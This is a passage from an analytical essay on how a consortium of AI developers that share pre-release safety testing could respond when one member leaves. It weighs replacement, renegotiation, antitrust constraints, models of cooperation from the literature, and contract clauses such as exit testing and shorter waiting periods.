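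The partners could lower s by telling A less, but some secrecy would hurt them too. If they find a jailbreak that also works on A's models and don't warn A, someone may use it to cause an accident that damages the whole industry. They can more safely withhold private test results, reports of attempts to copy models, and any certificate that customers value.

### What it would cost to replace A

Few developers could replace the one that left. In March 2026, White House official Ryan Baasch counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). A consortium of five might already include most of them. A start-up could contribute testers or money, but not a frontier model to test.

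F, with an s of 0.58, was getting 15 a year outside the group of five and could have had 18 as a sixth member. If the members would have admitted it, F must have had a reason for staying out that the example ignores and that was worth at least 3 a year to it, perhaps distrust of the members' security or worry about competition law. Leaving that reason aside, F would gain about 2.7 a year by taking A's place. If its objection is worth 6 a year, the partners would have to pay it about 3.3 a year to join. They might do better to address the objection than to pay F to join despite it.

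Some outsiders may be more willing to cooperate than their absence suggests. Just Security's summer 2026 article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was not in the Frontier Model Forum. In September, however, Musk proposed that rival developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Meta belongs to the Forum, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, ETV Bharat reports.

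Before admitting F, the partners would have to check its security, since it would see jailbreaks that work on their models and might get access to the models themselves. Suppose there is a one-in-fifty chance that F would leak material, and that a leak would mean a loss of 100 for the partners. Vetting that halved this chance would be worth 1 to them. An outside evaluator would need the same check, although it doesn't sell a competing model.

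Legal review may delay the partners more than the vetting does. Just Security reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission often take months to advise companies on a proposed collaboration. If the partners waited six months before admitting F, they would miss out on half of the 14 a year they could gain from a full replacement. The Justice Department can work faster, and ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, notes that the department expedited several advisory letters during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. These letters make a later case against the companies much less likely but do not rule it out.

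The partners also can't count on a sympathetic regulator. Fladgate reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations. He worried that they might be protecting themselves from new competitors.

### What new terms would cost

Renegotiating avoids the search for a replacement, but A still knows which jailbreaks worked on the partners' models, and perhaps which flaws they have not yet fixed. It also knows the consortium's private tests and could train its models to pass them. The partners may have to fix old flaws sooner than planned and write new tests, whether or not they change anything else.

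The partners also have to keep releasing models while they negotiate. If each of the four releases a model every two months, three months of talks will overlap with six releases, so they should agree at the outset which rules apply in the meantime. Otherwise, a partner with a release due next week could demand a shorter test in return for its signature.

The partners' biggest disadvantage may be the time they lose to A, which no longer waits 30 days. Just Security cites testimony by the Forum's executive director that American models now lead foreign ones by only 4 to 6 months, down from 12 to 18. A 30-day wait would use up between a sixth and a quarter of that lead, and a 90-day wait between half and three quarters. A's models may be much closer to the partners' than foreign models are, in which case even a 30-day wait could let A overtake them.

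How much this hurts depends on what a developer gains by being first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and knows more about what customers want. The partners should look at how many customers they lost because of earlier delays before deciding that they can't wait.

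### What has been written about cooperation between developers

Askell and colleagues treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. A company cooperates if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

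- high trust between developers
- large shared gains from cooperating
- small losses for a company that cooperates when others do not
- small gains for a company that defects
- large shared losses if everyone defects

These conditions help explain A's exit. The 30-day wait increases both what A gains by leaving and what the others lose by continuing without A. But this framework only covers the choice between cooperating and defecting, not whether the remaining companies should recruit a replacement or change their terms.

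In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that if one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and the others stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. They suggest four ways to organise this: public pressure, a contract between the developers, separate contracts with a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. They think the shared auditor is especially promising.

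They also consider what happens if a developer breaks its promise. Under a contract, it could pay the penalty and carry on, though this would probably severely damage its reputation. They note that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which having developers scrutinise one another's work was among the least popular ideas, although more people agreed with it than disagreed.

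Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is about competition law. Felstead (2025) proposes legal protections for several kinds of cooperation, from sharing incident reports to pooling computing power. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that the features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for defectors, are also evidence of an agreement that may be illegal. He considers separate contracts with a shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement, though still risky if one developer's failed test stops another from releasing its model.

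*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) presents a formal model in which any two developers can make a deal, but finding each other isn't worthwhile without an intermediary. Deals also speed up development, so they increase the expected harm unless the developers pay a fee that reflects it. The first developer to deploy and its follower suffer the same loss if something goes wrong, so the loss cancels out when a developer compares going first with going second. A larger potential disaster therefore does not by itself make going first less attractive.

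Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about self-restraint. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Their formulas indicate how large the risk must be. Suppose that safety research advances at 60 per cent of the firms' top speed, and that both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced but by 6 per cent if they kept pace with safety. If racing carried an effective risk of disaster above 4 per cent a year, two equally capable firms that start level with safety would each prefer that both keep pace rather than both race, though each would still be tempted to pull ahead.

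Very little of this work models exit. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so when one stops cooperating, no group remains to replace it or renegotiate. The matchmaker model explains why deals are rare but doesn't cover what the other parties do when one of them leaves. The thresholds of 0.75 and 0.52 therefore rest on a general model of public goods, and nobody has tested them on AI developers.

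### Whether a consortium of four is worth having

The four partners have reason to continue because shared testing still makes their own models safer. Each gets 10 together and 5.5 alone, so the consortium is worth keeping as long as running it, including delays from waiting for tests, takes less than 4.5 a year from each.

One objection is that a single developer outside the consortium could cause the accident that the members are trying to prevent. Alaga and Schuett make this point about voluntary pauses. Its force depends on how much riskier the outsider is. Suppose that each developer has a 4 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, that testing halves this for members, and that accidents at different developers are independent:

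| | A's risk is 4 per cent | A's risk is 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The four partners keep testing | 15.0 per cent chance of an accident | 20.3 per cent |
| Nobody tests | 21.7 per cent | 26.6 per cent |

Testing by the four partners lowers the total risk by more than 6 percentage points in either case, so it is still useful even when a reckless outsider makes everyone less safe.

The stronger argument against continuing is competition. Suppose each partner loses 3 a year in business because it waits for tests and A doesn't. Each then gets 7 in the consortium, which is still better than 5.5 alone. But if s is 0.58, B would get about 7.7 by leaving while the other three stayed. That would give C and D even more reason to leave, and all of them would end up with 5.5. B would stay if it foresaw this, but it might not, especially with a major release coming up.

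Waiting could also make the industry less safe. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". If customers move from the four partners to A, more people will use models that the consortium has not tested. The table leaves this out because it holds A's risk constant whatever the partners do.

The partners could keep most of the benefit by shortening the wait. If cutting it from 30 days to 10 reduced each partner's loss from the delay from 3 to 1, each would get 9, minus any loss from flaws the shorter tests missed. This would be an improvement if the loss from missed flaws were less than 2 per partner. If it were less than about 1.3, B would also have no reason to leave, even if it expected the others to stay. The partners could also release on time and continue testing afterwards, but they would find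 some flaws only after the public had started using the model.

Four partners that test thoroughly and fix what they find have good reason to continue. If they mainly hold meetings and write reports, or find problems too late to delay a release, the consortium takes up their time without making their models much safer. They can check by counting the flaws from the past year that a developer missed, the shared tests found, and the developer then fixed before release.

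### Clauses that would help

The most valuable clause would keep A's models open to testing after it leaves. The partners can't replace this access, so they could require any departing member to let an independent evaluator test its next major model, or every model for a year. The evaluator would tell the partners only about flaws that might affect them. A might refuse to join on these terms, so the period should be short, and the evaluator should have no power to delay A's releases.

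Separate contracts with a shared auditor would make any exit less disruptive. If A cancelled its contract, the contracts with B, C, D and E would continue, and nobody would need to sign a new agreement. The partners could also keep a second evaluator on standby, with its security checks already done, to take over A's share of the testing within days.

Requiring A to delete test material and keep its contents confidential would deal with part of what A already knows. The clause should also forbid A from training its models on the consortium's tests. These terms can't erase what A's staff have learned, so the partners should still replace the most important tests.

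After an exit, the developer and its former partners should keep warning each other about serious flaws. A would report serious incidents for a year, and the partners would tell A about any jailbreak that threatened the public. Laws like the one Australia plans may eventually require some of this, but Piper Alderman points out that the government did not say in its announcement whether it would limit how others could use the information in incident reports. A developer may report less if it expects its former partners to use the reports against it, so the contract should allow them to use the reports only for safety.

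The waiting period should shorten automatically if a developer at the frontier stops taking part. If A knew that its exit would cut the partners' wait from 30 days to 10, it could expect a lead of 10 days instead of 30. This clause would help the partners after an exit and make leaving less attractive, and few of their other options do both. Testing would be less thorough in the shorter period, so the laboratory should decide in advance which tests it would keep.

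An exit fee looks less useful here. A developer that expects to earn billions from an early release would pay almost any fee it had agreed to, and a penalty for releasing early is the kind of term Felstead thinks would attract a competition case. A deposit that covers the cost of replacing A's testers would be easier to justify, because it pays for a loss the partners can document and doesn't depend on when A releases its models.

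A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 could reduce the legal risk. According to a Just Security article by people who helped develop the proposal, it would protect companies that share information about specified AI security risks or coordinate delays to address them. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. Until a law like this passes, the partners could describe their rules for admitting and replacing members when they first ask the department for its view, which might avoid another review of several months when A leaves.
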